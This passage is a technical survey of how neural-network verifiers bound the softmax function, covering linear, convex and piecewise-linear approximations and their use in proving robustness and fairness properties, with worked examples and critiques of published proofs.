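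Such bounds came from work on transformers, networks whose attention layers use softmax to compute the weight each word gives to the others. Later layers process these weights, so a verifier must track how they depend on the input. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues bounded each step of softmax with straight lines. Bonaert and colleagues refined the approach in 2021, and Wei and colleagues combined the two versions as a baseline for their own bounds.

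Let d_j = z_j - z_1, which ranges from a_j to b_j, and let q = 1 + sum over j ≠ 1 of exp(d_j). Then p_1 = 1/q. The derivation has two steps.

The exponential curves upwards. A chord, the straight line between two points on the curve, therefore lies above it between those points, and a tangent lies below it everywhere. For a single difference d between a and b,

- exp(d) ≤ exp(a) + (d - a)·(exp(b) - exp(a)) / (b - a)
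- exp(d) ≥ exp(t)·(d - t + 1)

for any tangent point t. Adding these up over the classes bounds q from above and below by linear functions.

The choice of t affects only precision, provided the tangent stays positive over the whole range. The sum of the exponentials goes into a denominator, and if its lower bound reached zero, the reciprocal would have no upper bound. Shi and colleagues prefer the midpoint of the range, but the tangent there can be negative at the lower end, a, so they cap t slightly below a + 1, which keeps the tangent positive at a. Bonaert and colleagues choose the t at which the tangent is parallel to the chord, which minimises the area between the lines. Wei and colleagues use the smaller of this parallel point and a + 1.

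Shi and colleagues also started from the original formula, exp(z_1) divided by the sum of all exponentials, which requires an additional pair of linear bounds for a product of two varying quantities. Bonaert and colleagues avoided the product by working with differences. This also makes t = a + 1 safe, because the constant 1 in q keeps the denominator positive.

The second step treats 1/q in the same way, since it also curves upwards for positive q. If q lies between q_low and q_high, then

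- 1/q ≤ 1/q_low + 1/q_high - q / (q_low·q_high)
- 1/q ≥ (2 - q/s) / s

where s is again a tangent point. Wei and colleagues use the larger of √(q_low·q_high), which makes the tangent parallel to the chord, and q_high/2, which keeps the bound from becoming negative. Since 1/q falls as q rises, the lower bound on p_1 uses the upper bound on q, and vice versa.

Two classes are enough to see how much precision this costs. Let the difference d = z_2 - z_1 range over [-2, 2], and compare the bounds at d = 0, where p_1 is exactly 0.5. (The tool has to bound p_1 for every d in the range at once, so it cannot just insert the exact value at one point.)

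1. The chord of the exponential at 0 is (exp(-2) + exp(2))/2 = 3.76, so q is at most 4.76.
2. The tangent point is a + 1 = -1, and the tangent at 0 is 2·exp(-1) = 0.74, so q is at least 1.74.
3. Over the whole range, these lines put q between 1 and 8.39. The tangent point for the reciprocal is 8.39/2 = 4.19.
4. The lower bound on p_1 is (2 - 4.76/4.19)/4.19 = 0.206.
5. The upper bound is 1 + 0.119 - 0.119·1.74 = 0.912.

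The interval bound for the same range is 0.119 to 0.881, so the linear upper bound is looser than the constant one at this point. The tangent to the exponential falls to zero at d = -2, where the exponential itself is 0.135, so the linear upper bound on the probability is 1 at that end of the range. A tool can soundly use the smaller of the two upper bounds, which is why Wei and colleagues add the interval bounds to their optimisation problems.

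In the example with z_2 = h and z_3 = -h, the linear lower bound never falls below 0.701, which proves a threshold of 0.7 that the interval bound could not.

The advantage of linear bounds over interval bounds grows sharply with depth. Shi and colleagues used transformers to classify restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative, and computed how far the numerical representation of one word could move before the class might change. With one layer, their linear bounds certified an average distance of 0.483, and interval bounds certified 0.00031. With three layers, the distances were 0.072 and less than 0.000000001. The nearest real word that changed the class was about 1.0 to 1.1 away at both depths, so the linear bounds also lost much of their precision as layers were added. The averages cover only ten reviews, and the comparison involves every operation in the transformer, not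 just softmax.

### Probabilities that sum to one

Bounding each probability separately allows combinations that softmax cannot produce. In the three-class box, the interval bounds are 0.665 to 0.936 for class 1, 0.045 to 0.259 for class 2 and 0.016 to 0.107 for class 3. The three upper bounds add up to 1.30, but softmax outputs must sum to 1. Bonaert and colleagues added this constraint, which Shi and colleagues had not used. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists it among the techniques that made their verification faster and more precise.

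When the logits are independent, the interval for each single probability is already exact, so requiring the probabilities to sum to one cannot tighten it. This constraint can still tighten bounds on several probabilities together. For example, the upper bounds for classes 2 and 3 add up to 0.366, but class 1 has a probability of at least 0.665, so classes 2 and 3 can have at most 0.335 combined.

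The constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 can also tighten a loose bound on the function. In the two-class example at d = 0, the linear lower bound for class 2 is 0.206, by symmetry, so the probability of class 1 is at most 0.794. This is much less than the 0.912 from its own upper bound. The sum is only one of the relations between the outputs, and tighter enclosures, such as those in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), also represent how the outputs vary together.

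### Convex bounds

The linear method replaces every curve with a straight line, even though an optimisation solver can handle some curves. It can do so as long as the allowed combinations of logits and probability form a convex set. This requires the lower bound on p_1 to be convex (curving upwards) and the upper bound to be concave (curving downwards). Softmax itself is neither, since with two classes it is an S-shaped curve that is convex on the left and concave on the right.

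Wei and colleagues derived two families of convex bounds. Both come from breaking softmax into simple functions. Each function serves as its own upper or lower bound, whichever its curvature allows, and a chord serves as the other bound.

The exponential-reciprocal bounds follow the same two steps as the linear ones. The sum q = 1 + sum of exp(d_j) is convex, so it can serve as its own lower bound, and only the upper bound needs chords. The reciprocal is convex too and is treated the same way. With p_low and p_high for the ends of the interval bound, the result is

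- lower bound: 1 / (1 + sum of the chords)
- upper bound: p_low + p_high - p_low·p_high·(1 + sum of exp(d_j))

These bounds are never looser than the linear ones, whatever the number of classes. The linear lower bound puts the same chords into a tangent of the reciprocal, which lies below the reciprocal. The upper bound improves because it uses the exponentials instead of their tangents, and because its chord of the reciprocal starts at the true minimum of q instead of an underestimate. In the two-class example at d = 0, the lower bound is 1/4.76 = 0.210, which differs only slightly from the linear one, and the upper bound is 1 - 0.105·2 = 0.790, which is much tighter than the linear one.

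The log-sum-exp bounds start from the logarithm of p_1, which is

r = -log(1 + sum over j ≠ 1 of exp(d_j)),

and then recover p_1 as exp(r). Log-sum-exp is convex, so r is concave and can stay exact in the upper bound. The exponential exp(r) has the wrong curvature there, so a chord between log p_low and log p_high replaces it:

upper bound = p_low + (p_high - p_low)·(r - log p_low) / (log p_high - log p_low).

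At d = 0, r is -0.693, which is 71.7% of the way from its minimum of -2.127 to its maximum of -0.127. Linear interpolation then gives 0.119 + 0.717·0.762 = 0.665.

The lower bound instead keeps exp(r) exact and bounds r from below. With two classes, r depends on a single difference, so a chord is enough to bound it. At d = 0 the chord's value is -1.127, the average of its values at the two ends, so the lower bound on the probability is exp(-1.127) = 0.324.

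With more classes, r depends on several differences, and no single chord covers them. Wei and colleagues instead replace each exponential inside the logarithm with a chord, in one of two ways. The first uses the original logits and gives the lower bound exp(z_1) divided by the sum of the chords of all the exp(z_j). The second subtracts the logit whose range has the highest midpoint from every logit before taking the chords. Most of the resulting differences are negative, where the exponential is flatter and a chord approximates it more closely, but their ranges are usually wider. If class 1 has the highest midpoint, the second version is identical to the exponential-reciprocal lower bound.

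### Which bounds are tighter

Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one, for any number of classes. Both bounds are weighted averages of p_low and p_high, with different weights. The weight on p_high depends on how far q is from its maximum in the exponential-reciprocal bound, and on how far log q is from its maximum in the log-sum-exp bound. The logarithm rises more slowly as q grows, so log q is closer to its maximum, as a fraction of its range, than q is, and the log-sum-exp bound puts less weight on p_high.

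For lower bounds, the proof covers only the two-class case. In that case, the exponential-reciprocal bound is a weighted harmonic mean of p_low and p_high, and the log-sum-exp bound is their geometric mean with the same weights. A harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean with the same weights, so the log-sum-exp bound is at least as tight. At d = 0 the weights are equal, and the harmonic and geometric means of 0.119 and 0.881 are 0.210 and 0.324, the values computed above.

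With three classes the order can already fail, as it does at the centre of the box from the running example:

| Bound | Two classes, d = 0 | Three classes, centre of the box |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.844 |
| Interval | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.665 to 0.936 |
| Linear | 0.206 to 0.912 | 0.776 to 0.877 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 to 0.790 | 0.778 to 0.863 |
| Log-sum-exp, original logits | 0.324 to 0.665 | 0.748 to 0.854 |

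For three classes, the log-sum-exp lower bound computed from the original logits is 0.748, which is below even the linear bound. Subtracting the top logit first raises it to 0.778, the same value as the exponential-reciprocal bound.

If every point of the box is reachable, the interval bound is the exact minimum, so none of the function bounds can prove a higher threshold. They help when the network cannot produce some combinations of logits. In the example with z_2 = h and z_3 = -h, the minimum of the exponential-reciprocal lower bound is 0.705, which equals the true minimum, because the bound's chords touch the exponentials at the ends of the ranges.

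To compare the bounds' tightness in general, Wei and colleagues generated 100 random boxes for each setting, drew 1,000 points from each box, and measured the average gap between each bound and the true probability. With 16 classes and logits that could vary by 1 in either direction, the log-sum-exp upper bound consistently had about half the gap of the exponential-reciprocal one. For low-probability classes, the linear upper bound's gap was at least ten times that of the constant interval bound, and with 128 classes it was more than a hundred times as large. When the logits could vary by only 0.2, the linear bound had a smaller gap than the constant one.

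Using the original logits gave a better lower bound when the network's largest probability averaged below about 0.8, and subtracting the largest logit gave a better one above about 0.9. The higher range matters more for a confidence threshold such as 0.9. In that case, the log-sum-exp lower bound on the top class's probability is the same as the exponential-reciprocal one, so the log-sum-exp approach gives no improvement.

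### What a convex solver costs

Linear bounds take little computation because substituting one linear function into another gives a linear function. A tool can work backwards through the layers until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. Finding the lowest value of this bound over a box of inputs requires no search, because the minimum occurs when inputs with positive coefficients are at the low end of their ranges and inputs with negative coefficients are at the high end. If the tool instead keeps the constraints of all the layers together, it can pass them to a linear programming solver.

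Neither method can handle a constraint that contains an exponential, a logarithm or a reciprocal. Such a constraint needs a convex optimisation solver, which approaches the best value iteratively. Because the problem is convex, any local optimum is also a global one. The solver's answer is still approximate, so a strict proof has to account for the remaining error.

Wei and colleagues tested softmax bounds on deep ensembles, each made of five separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged. They used two measures of how bad the probabilities could become under small changes to an image. The negative log-likelihood is -log of the probability of the correct class, and the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). Maximising a sum of squares is not a convex problem, so they replaced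 each square with a chord. They also used a standard linear relaxation for ReLU, so the results include looseness from the hidden layers.

The table gives upper bounds on the average negative log-likelihood over the first 100 test images, and lower values are better. In the middle column, Wei and colleagues paired the exponential-reciprocal lower bound with the log-sum-exp upper bound, because the solver did not converge with the exponential-reciprocal upper bound. The right-hand column uses the log-sum-exp lower bound with the largest logit subtracted.

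| Images and change per pixel | Unchanged images | Linear | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2/256 | 0.105 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| MNIST, 4/256 | 0.105 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/256 | 1.538 | 2.118 | 2.014 | 2.028 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/256 | 1.538 | 3.087 | 2.940 | 3.013 |

The convex bounds were slightly tighter in every case. On MNIST with changes of 4/256, the scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct class of 0.48 with linear bounds and 0.50 with log-sum-exp bounds, compared with 0.90 on the unchanged images. Some of that drop is a real effect of the changes and some comes from the relaxations, but the upper bounds alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes. The Brier scores improved similarly little, from 0.417 to 0.403 in the same MNIST setting.

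Solving took 10.9 seconds per MNIST image with linear bounds and about 92 seconds with convex ones. For CIFAR-10, it took 19.5 and about 95 seconds. Wei and colleagues used general-purpose software that takes time to convert each problem into a standard form, and they treat the timings only as evidence that the convex problems are solvable.

### Straight lines from curved bounds

A tool can get part of the benefit of convex bounds without a convex solver by using tangent planes. A tangent plane to a convex lower bound lies below it, so it is also a sound lower bound. Similarly, a tangent plane to a concave upper bound is a sound upper bound. These linear bounds differ from the earlier ones because the tool approximates softmax once, as a whole, instead of approximating each step and accumulating the errors.

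Wei and colleagues tried these tangent planes on three MNIST networks with attention layers, using the first 500 test images. The task was local robustness, so the softmax in question sat inside the network and the percentages concern the predicted class, not its confidence. With changes of up to 5/256 per pixel, the shares of images certified were:

| Network | Accuracy | Linear | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp, original logits | Log-sum-exp, largest subtracted |
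|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2% | 67.8% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Large | 99% | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |

For the medium network, changing only the softmax bounds more than doubled the number of proofs. Over all three networks and three perturbation sizes, the best single method certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and running all four methods certified 2,628. The gains were much smaller for a transformer that classified film reviews. With a perturbation of 0.1, the share certified rose from 45.0% with the earlier linear bounds to 47.2% with the best tangent planes, which came from the log-sum-exp bounds on the original logits.

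## A piecewise-linear softmax for global robustness and fairness

The linear and convex bounds on softmax depend on the ranges of the logits and loosen as those ranges widen. They work for small changes to one image, but a claim about every input a network could receive involves very wide ranges. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used an approximation whose error depends on the number of classes and not on the ranges. It is piecewise linear, so the solver Marabou can process it. They used it to prove robustness and fairness over the whole input space of several small networks.

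### Robustness for every pair of inputs

Without a confidence threshold, every network with a decision boundary fails global robustness, however small ε is. Earlier work avoided this problem in other ways. Two fairness verifiers, by Khedr and Shoukry and by Biswas and Rajan, divide the input space by its categorical attributes and compare only inputs in the same part. A network then passes only if changing a continuous attribute alone never changes its predicted class, which is too strict for most classifiers. Leino and colleagues add a "no answer" class, which their network outputs when the two highest probabilities are too close, and they relax the robustness requirement at those inputs.

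Athavale and colleagues took the idea of using confidence from work on security classifiers. Their property covers all pairs of inputs x and x':

if x and x' are close and the confidence on x is above τ, then x and x' have the same class.

In effect, the property limits how steeply confidence can rise near a decision boundary. In a continuous network, confidence is at most 0.5 at the boundary and reaches τ only some distance away, and the property holds if this distance is always greater than ε. Athavale and colleagues (2026) use an example with a single input x and the logits x and 0. The boundary is at x = 0, and confidence exceeds 0.75 only when x is more than log 3, or about 1.10, from it. The network is therefore robust at τ = 0.75 for any ε up to about 1.10. If the logits were 10·x and 0, confidence would rise ten times as fast and the largest ε would be about 0.11.

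The property covers every pair of inputs in both orders, so a change of class violates it if the network's confidence on either input is above τ, however low its confidence on the other.

### Fairness as a property of pairs

The same property expresses fairness if "close" is defined differently. Athavale and colleagues measure distance separately for each attribute, using the absolute difference for numbers and, for categories, 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. Robustness requires every attribute to stay within its own tolerance, so any tolerance below 1 keeps a categorical attribute fixed.

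The fairness property separates sensitive attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, from the rest. It covers pairs of inputs whose sensitive attributes differ and whose other attributes differ by no more than their tolerances. It guarantees that a confident decision about one person would be the same for a nearly identical person of a different gender or ethnicity. Because the formula requires all the sensitive attributes to differ at once, listing gender and ethnicity together would leave out pairs that differ only in gender. The experiments test one attribute at a time.

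*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts both definitions to networks with binary inputs, where the tolerance is a whole number. It treats robustness as the special case of fairness with no sensitive attributes.

A high threshold makes fairness a weak requirement. Suppose that changing a sensitive attribute moves the margin of a two-class network by a fixed amount s, and that the margin can take any value. The network then passes at threshold τ exactly when s is at most log(τ / (1 - τ)). For τ = 0.9 the limit is 2.2, so changing the attribute can multiply the odds of a class by nine. A network at this limit could be 90% confident about one applicant and undecided about another who differs only in ethnicity, and still pass.

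### Two copies of one network

Ordinary verifiers check one run of a network at a time, but a violation of these properties consists of two runs. Computer scientists call them 2-safety properties. One standard way to check them is self-composition, which treats two copies of a program as a single program. The method comes from program verification, where it can show that a program does not leak secret information.

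For a network, both copies have the same weights, but each has its own variables for its inputs, neurons and outputs. A network with 4 inputs becomes one with 8, the first four for x and the other four for x'. The condition that x and x' are close becomes a set of constraints on these 8 inputs. The verifier then looks for a violation, which is an assignment with three features:

- x and x' are close
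- the confidence on x is above τ
- x and x' have different classes

Marabou accepts linear equations and inequalities, ReLU, maximum, absolute value and statements joined by "or". It has no operator for an input's class or for "not equal", so Athavale and colleagues run a separate query for each class i. The query requires output i of the first copy to equal the maximum of that copy's outputs, which puts x in class i. It also requires output i of the second copy to differ from the maximum of that copy's outputs, which puts x' in another class. They replace "differ" with one check for "less than" and one for "greater than". Only one of these checks can find a solution, because a maximum is never smaller than one of its own members. If no query has a solution, the property holds.

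The second copy makes the search much harder. If the inputs to 20 ReLU neurons can be either positive or negative, one network has about a million combinations of signs, and two copies have about a trillion. The queries also cover the whole input space, so the input constraints determine few of these signs in advance. This restricts the method to small networks, regardless of how it handles softmax.

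### Softmax as a sigmoid

The first copy also needs a confidence, and here the approximation of softmax comes in. Athavale and colleagues start by rewriting softmax without any approximation. Let L_i be the log-sum-exp of all logits except z_i:

L_i = log(sum over j ≠ i of exp(z_j)).

Softmax in terms of differences between logits then becomes

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(L_i - z_i)) = sigmoid(z_i - L_i).

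This turns a function of n logits into a function of one number. The remaining difficulty is L_i, which they replace with the largest of the other logits. A sum of n - 1 positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most n - 1 times as large. Taking logarithms gives

max over j ≠ i of z_j ≤ L_i ≤ (max over j ≠ i of z_j) + log(n - 1).

Write m_i for z_i minus the largest other logit. For the top class, this is the smallest of its margins. The probability then lies between two sigmoids:

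sigmoid(m_i - log(n - 1)) ≤ p_i ≤ sigmoid(m_i).

The lower bound is exact when all the other logits are equal, and the upper bound is nearly exact when one of those logits is far above the rest. With two classes, log(n - 1) is 0, so both bounds equal the true probability.

Athavale and colleagues print the lower bound with plus log(n - 1), but the sign should be minus. With three equal logits, every class has probability 1/3. The formula gives 1/3 with a minus sign but 2/3 with a plus sign, which is too high to be a lower bound. The wrong sign appears in both the preprint and the version published at the 2024 Computer Aided Verification conference. It does not affect the theorem on the error bound, because the proof uses the correct formula.

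In the three-class box from the running example, the smallest possible value of m_1 is 2 - 1 = 1, so the lower bound on the confidence in class 1 is

1 / (1 + 2·exp(-1)) = 0.576.

This bound is too low to prove the claim of at least 0.6, even though the true minimum is 0.665, at the corner (2, 1, 0). The second and third logits are 1 and 0 there, but the bound treats both as 1.

Dividing the box into smaller ones does not tighten the sigmoid bound at that corner, because the formula gives 0.576 there even if the box shrinks to a single point, whereas interval, linear and convex bounds become exact as the ranges shrink. The sigmoid bound's advantage is that it does not loosen as the ranges widen. At the centre of the box, where the true confidence is 0.844, it gives a lower bound of 0.787, compared with 0.776 for the linear bound and 0.778 for the exponential-reciprocal one. The last two would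 fall further if the box grew.

### A sigmoid made of straight segments

Marabou still cannot process the sigmoid itself, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it with straight segments. They compute these with the Remez algorithm, which minimizes the largest error. With an allowed error of 0.005, the approximation has 35 segments. The segments cover inputs from about -5.3 to 5.3, where the sigmoid rises from 0.005 to 0.995.

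A program would normally choose the right segment with an if-then rule, but Marabou has none. The shape of the sigmoid offers a way around this. Its left half curves upwards, so among the lines that approximate it, the right one at any point is the highest. Its right half curves downwards, so there the right one is the lowest. A maximum can therefore select the segment on the left, and a minimum can do so on the right. With two lines for each half, q_1 and q_2 on the left and q_3 and q_4 on the right, the whole approximation is

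S = min(max(0, q_1, q_2), 0.5) + max(min(1, q_3, q_4), 0.5) - 0.5.

The limits of 0.5 switch off the half that does not apply. For example, take these rough lines:

- q_1 = 0.2 + 0.04·v
- q_2 = q_3 = 0.5 + 0.19·v
- q_4 = 0.8 + 0.04·v

At v = 1, the left part has a maximum of 0.69, which the limit reduces to 0.5. The right part is the minimum of 1, 0.69 and 0.84, which is 0.69. The total is 0.5 + 0.69 - 0.5 = 0.69, and the true sigmoid is 0.73. (The paper prints the 0.5 and the 1 in the right part the other way round, which would make that part equal to 1 everywhere.)

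For each class, the tool subtracts the largest other logit from that class's logit and applies this function to the difference. The largest result serves as the network's confidence. Below, "the surrogate" means the network with this replacement for softmax, and "surrogate confidence" means its confidence. The many maximum and minimum operations give Marabou more cases to search. When the threshold is fixed, the tool could avoid them by comparing m_i with a fixed number, as later work does, because the sigmoid is always increasing.

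### The largest error

To prove anything about the real network, Athavale and colleagues need to know how far the surrogate confidence can fall below the real one. They compute the gap between the two sigmoid bounds for the top class. With α = exp(-m_i), which lies between 0 and 1, the gap is

1 / (1 + α) - 1 / (1 + (n - 1)·α) = (n - 2)·α / ((1 + α)·(1 + (n - 1)·α)).

The gap is close to zero when α is small, which means that the top class is far ahead. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gap is largest at α = 1/√(n - 1), where it equals

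(n - 2) / (√(n - 1) + 1)².

The straight segments add twice the sigmoid error, because the approximation can be 0.005 too low and the surrogate subtracts another 0.005 to stay below the true value. The total error bound, b, is therefore the fraction above plus 0.01.

For two classes the fraction is 0, and for three it is 0.17. It reaches 0.33 for five classes and 0.50 for ten. (The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues puts the error for five classes at up to 0.40, which is more than this formula gives.)

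### Lowering the threshold

Checking the surrogate at τ would be unsound, because an input with a real confidence of 0.91 might have a surrogate confidence of 0.8, and a check at 0.9 would leave it out. Athavale and colleagues therefore lower the threshold by b, the largest possible error. They prove that if the surrogate has the property at τ - b, the real network has it at τ, provided that the surrogate confidence is above 1/2.

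Any violation in the real network is also a violation in the surrogate, for two reasons. First, if the real confidence on x is above τ, the surrogate confidence is above τ - b, so the check includes x. Second, if the surrogate gives some class a probability above 1/2, the real probability of that class is at least as high, so both networks assign x to the same class.

With three classes and τ = 0.9, the tool has to check the surrogate at a threshold of about 0.72. This check includes every input with a real confidence above 0.9, but it can also include inputs with a real confidence only slightly above 0.72. A counterexample among the latter would be spurious for τ = 0.9. Athavale and colleagues (2026) inspected such counterexamples on larger networks and found that they were spurious wherever their newer tool had proved the property.

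The theorem requires the surrogate confidence to be above 1/2, so it covers only thresholds τ for which τ - b is at least 1/2. With ten classes, the fraction in b alone is 0.50, so τ would have to be at least 1, which no confidence can exceed. Athavale and colleagues say their method is suitable for two to five outputs because the error grows with the number of outputs.

Using the largest error at every confidence is unnecessarily cautious. With ten classes, the gap is largest where the lower bound is 0.25 and the upper bound is 0.75. A surrogate confidence of 0.25 is below 1/2, so the theorem never applies there. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the error at the confidence that matters. If the real confidence is above τ, the exponentials exp(z_j - z_i) for the other classes add up to less than (1 - τ)/τ. The largest of them, α, is then also below this value, and leaving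 aside the sigmoid error, the surrogate confidence is above

τ / (τ + (n - 1)·(1 - τ)).

This is at least 1/2 whenever τ is at least (n - 1)/n. For ten classes, the theorem would then cover thresholds from 0.9 upwards. To prove the property at τ = 0.99, the tool would check the surrogate at 0.917, and for τ = 0.95 it would check it at 0.679. The table compares the lowest thresholds that the two methods allow, again without the sigmoid error, which raises them slightly:

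| Classes | Largest error | Lowest τ with the largest error | Lowest τ with the error at τ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | none | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.82 | none | 0.99 |

With three classes, the lowest thresholds are almost the same, but the proofs still become easier. For τ = 0.9, the tool could check the surrogate at 0.82 (0.81 with the sigmoid error) instead of 0.72, which excludes many inputs that could cause false alarms.

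### The other input in the pair

The proof of the soundness theorem has a gap. Athavale and colleagues use the result for surrogate confidences above 1/2 to conclude that the surrogate and the real network agree on the class of both inputs. But the property sets no minimum confidence for x', and in a typical violation x' lies just across the boundary, where confidence is low. If its logits are 0.1, 0 and -5, its real confidence is 0.52, but its surrogate confidence is about 0.36, below the 1/2 that the result requires.

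The conclusion is still essentially correct. Subtracting the largest other logit from each class's logit gives a positive number for the top class and a negative number for every other class. The surrogate then shifts all these numbers by the same amount and applies the same non-decreasing function, so the top class still scores highest at any confidence, except possibly for ties where the approximated sigmoid is flat.

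A tool can avoid even these by comparing the logits of the second copy directly, since only the class of x' is needed, not its confidence. It can find the class of x the same way. The condition about 1/2 is then unnecessary, and the theorem extends to ten classes even with the largest error. For τ = 0.9, the tool would check the surrogate with a threshold of 0.39. The check would be sound, but it could include inputs with a real confidence of only 0.4, so false alarms would be likely.

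### Robustness of four small networks

Athavale and colleagues tested the method on networks they trained on four public datasets about people. The networks have up to 50 neurons, and adding more did not improve their accuracy. The 2026 paper gives 15 as the largest number of ReLU neurons, so the 50 probably includes inputs and outputs.

| Dataset | Prediction | Classes | Accuracy | Robustness proved for |
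|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 2 | 71% | τ above 0.75 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 2 | 77% | τ above 0.5 |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 2 | 94% | τ above 0.5 |
| COMPAS | Risk of reoffending | 3 | 74% | τ above 0.5 |

For German Credit, they varied ε from 0.001 to 1 and τ from 0.5 to 0.9. Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest threshold with a proof, which was 0.75 to the nearest 0.05. For the other three networks, every proof took 50 seconds or less.

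For networks with two classes, replacing log-sum-exp with the maximum introduces no error, but approximating the sigmoid still does. Athavale and colleagues describe the approximation as free of error in this case, yet by their theorem, checking the surrogate at 0.75 proves robustness at 0.76.

They also report that the German Credit network is robust above a confidence of 0.75 for all input distances. With no limit on distance, if a single input had confidence above 0.75, every other input would have to be in the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network predicts both classes. Its confidence therefore never exceeds 0.75, and the property holds only because no input meets its condition. The same reasoning would apply to the Adult and Law School networks if their proofs also extend to all distances. Each network would then either predict a single class or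 never exceed its confidence threshold.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can satisfy the property trivially. They respond that an accurate network should not have low confidence, and leave the problem to research on calibration, which tries to make confidence match accuracy.

### Fairness and the COMPAS counterexample

The fairness results cover two of the datasets:

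| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | τ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

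With two classes, confidence is above 0.5 unless the classes tie exactly. The German Credit proofs therefore cover nearly all applicants, and show that gender or age alone does not change the decision, except possibly when the two classes are almost tied. The COMPAS network passed the robustness check but failed the fairness check, which is possible because the robustness check keeps ethnicity fixed when the tolerance is below 1, while the fairness check requires it to change.

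A counterexample for a three-class network might be spurious, so Athavale and colleagues ran the real COMPAS network on the counterexample that Marabou had found for ethnicity. The network's real confidence was 0.969, and its decision changed when the person's ethnicity changed. They conclude that the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and that the range in between remains undecided.

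The proof at 0.999 is less certain than the counterexample, because the two results cannot both come from the theorem's method. Under the theorem, a proof at τ = 0.999 requires the surrogate to be fair at about 0.83. But by the formulas for three classes, an input with a real confidence of 0.969 has a surrogate confidence of at least 0.93. The pair that Marabou found would therefore also violate fairness at 0.83, and the proof would have failed. The robustness result for COMPAS does not fit the theorem either, since the theorem covers no threshold below 0.67 for three classes.

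The tool probably checked the stated thresholds directly, with a surrogate that overestimates confidence. The printed lower bound, with its plus sign, would produce such a surrogate. For an input with a real confidence of 0.969, it can give a value above 0.99, which would explain the counterexample at that threshold. Since an overestimate is sound without any shift, a wrong sign in the code would cause extra false alarms but no false proofs. The sigmoid error still matters because, at 0.005, it is five times the distance between 0.999 and 1. The proof at 0.999 is therefore valid only if the last segments of the approximation rise high enough.

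## Replacing a confidence threshold by margins between logits

The piecewise-linear surrogate approximates softmax at every level of confidence, but for a property with a fixed threshold τ, the verifier only has to check whether an input's confidence reaches τ. In October 2024, Teuber and colleagues therefore approximated only the set of logits whose confidence is at least τ. Their tool VeryDiff replaces the threshold with a minimum margin between logits, which takes a few linear inequalities instead of the 35-segment sigmoid that Athavale and colleagues had used.

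### The margin that a threshold implies

Suppose class i has a probability of at least τ. The other classes share at most 1 - τ, so none of them has more than that, and class i is at least τ/(1 - τ) times as probable as each of them. In terms of logits, this means that

z_i - z_j ≥ log(τ / (1 - τ)) for every j ≠ i.

For τ = 0.9, every margin must be at least log 9, or about 2.20, regardless of the number of classes. Together, the n - 1 inequalities define a polytope (a region with flat sides) that contains all logits giving class i a probability of at least τ. Teuber and colleagues prove this for thresholds from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1, where the margin would be infinite.

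The polytope also contains logits with lower confidence. The worst case is a tie among all the other classes, each exactly log(τ/(1 - τ)) below the top. The confidence is then the same lower limit as the one calculated earlier for the surrogate:

p_i = τ / (τ + (n - 1)·(1 - τ)).

With ten classes and τ = 0.9, each of the nine other classes is one ninth as probable as the top class. Together they are as probable as the top class, so its confidence is only 0.5. The table gives the lowest confidence that the margins allow:

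| τ | Margin | 3 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.910 |

The margin is exact for two classes, but for more classes it is a good approximation only when 1 - τ is small compared with 1/(n - 1). At τ = 0.5 the required margin is 0, so the tool checks every input that the network assigns to class i.

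### Comparison with a uniform error

The margin polytope's error depends on the threshold τ, whereas the surrogate's error bound is the same at every threshold. For ten classes, that bound is 0.50 plus twice the error of the sigmoid approximation, while the polytope's error is 0.50 at τ = 0.75, 0.40 at 0.9, 0.07 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. Teuber and colleagues prove that the polytope's largest error over all thresholds equals the surrogate's bound without the sigmoid term. They plot both for 2, 3, 5, 10 and 100 classes. The surrogate's bounds are horizontal lines, and each polytope curve touches its line only at τ = √(n - 1) / (√(n - 1) + 1), where n is the number of classes, then falls to zero as τ approaches 1.

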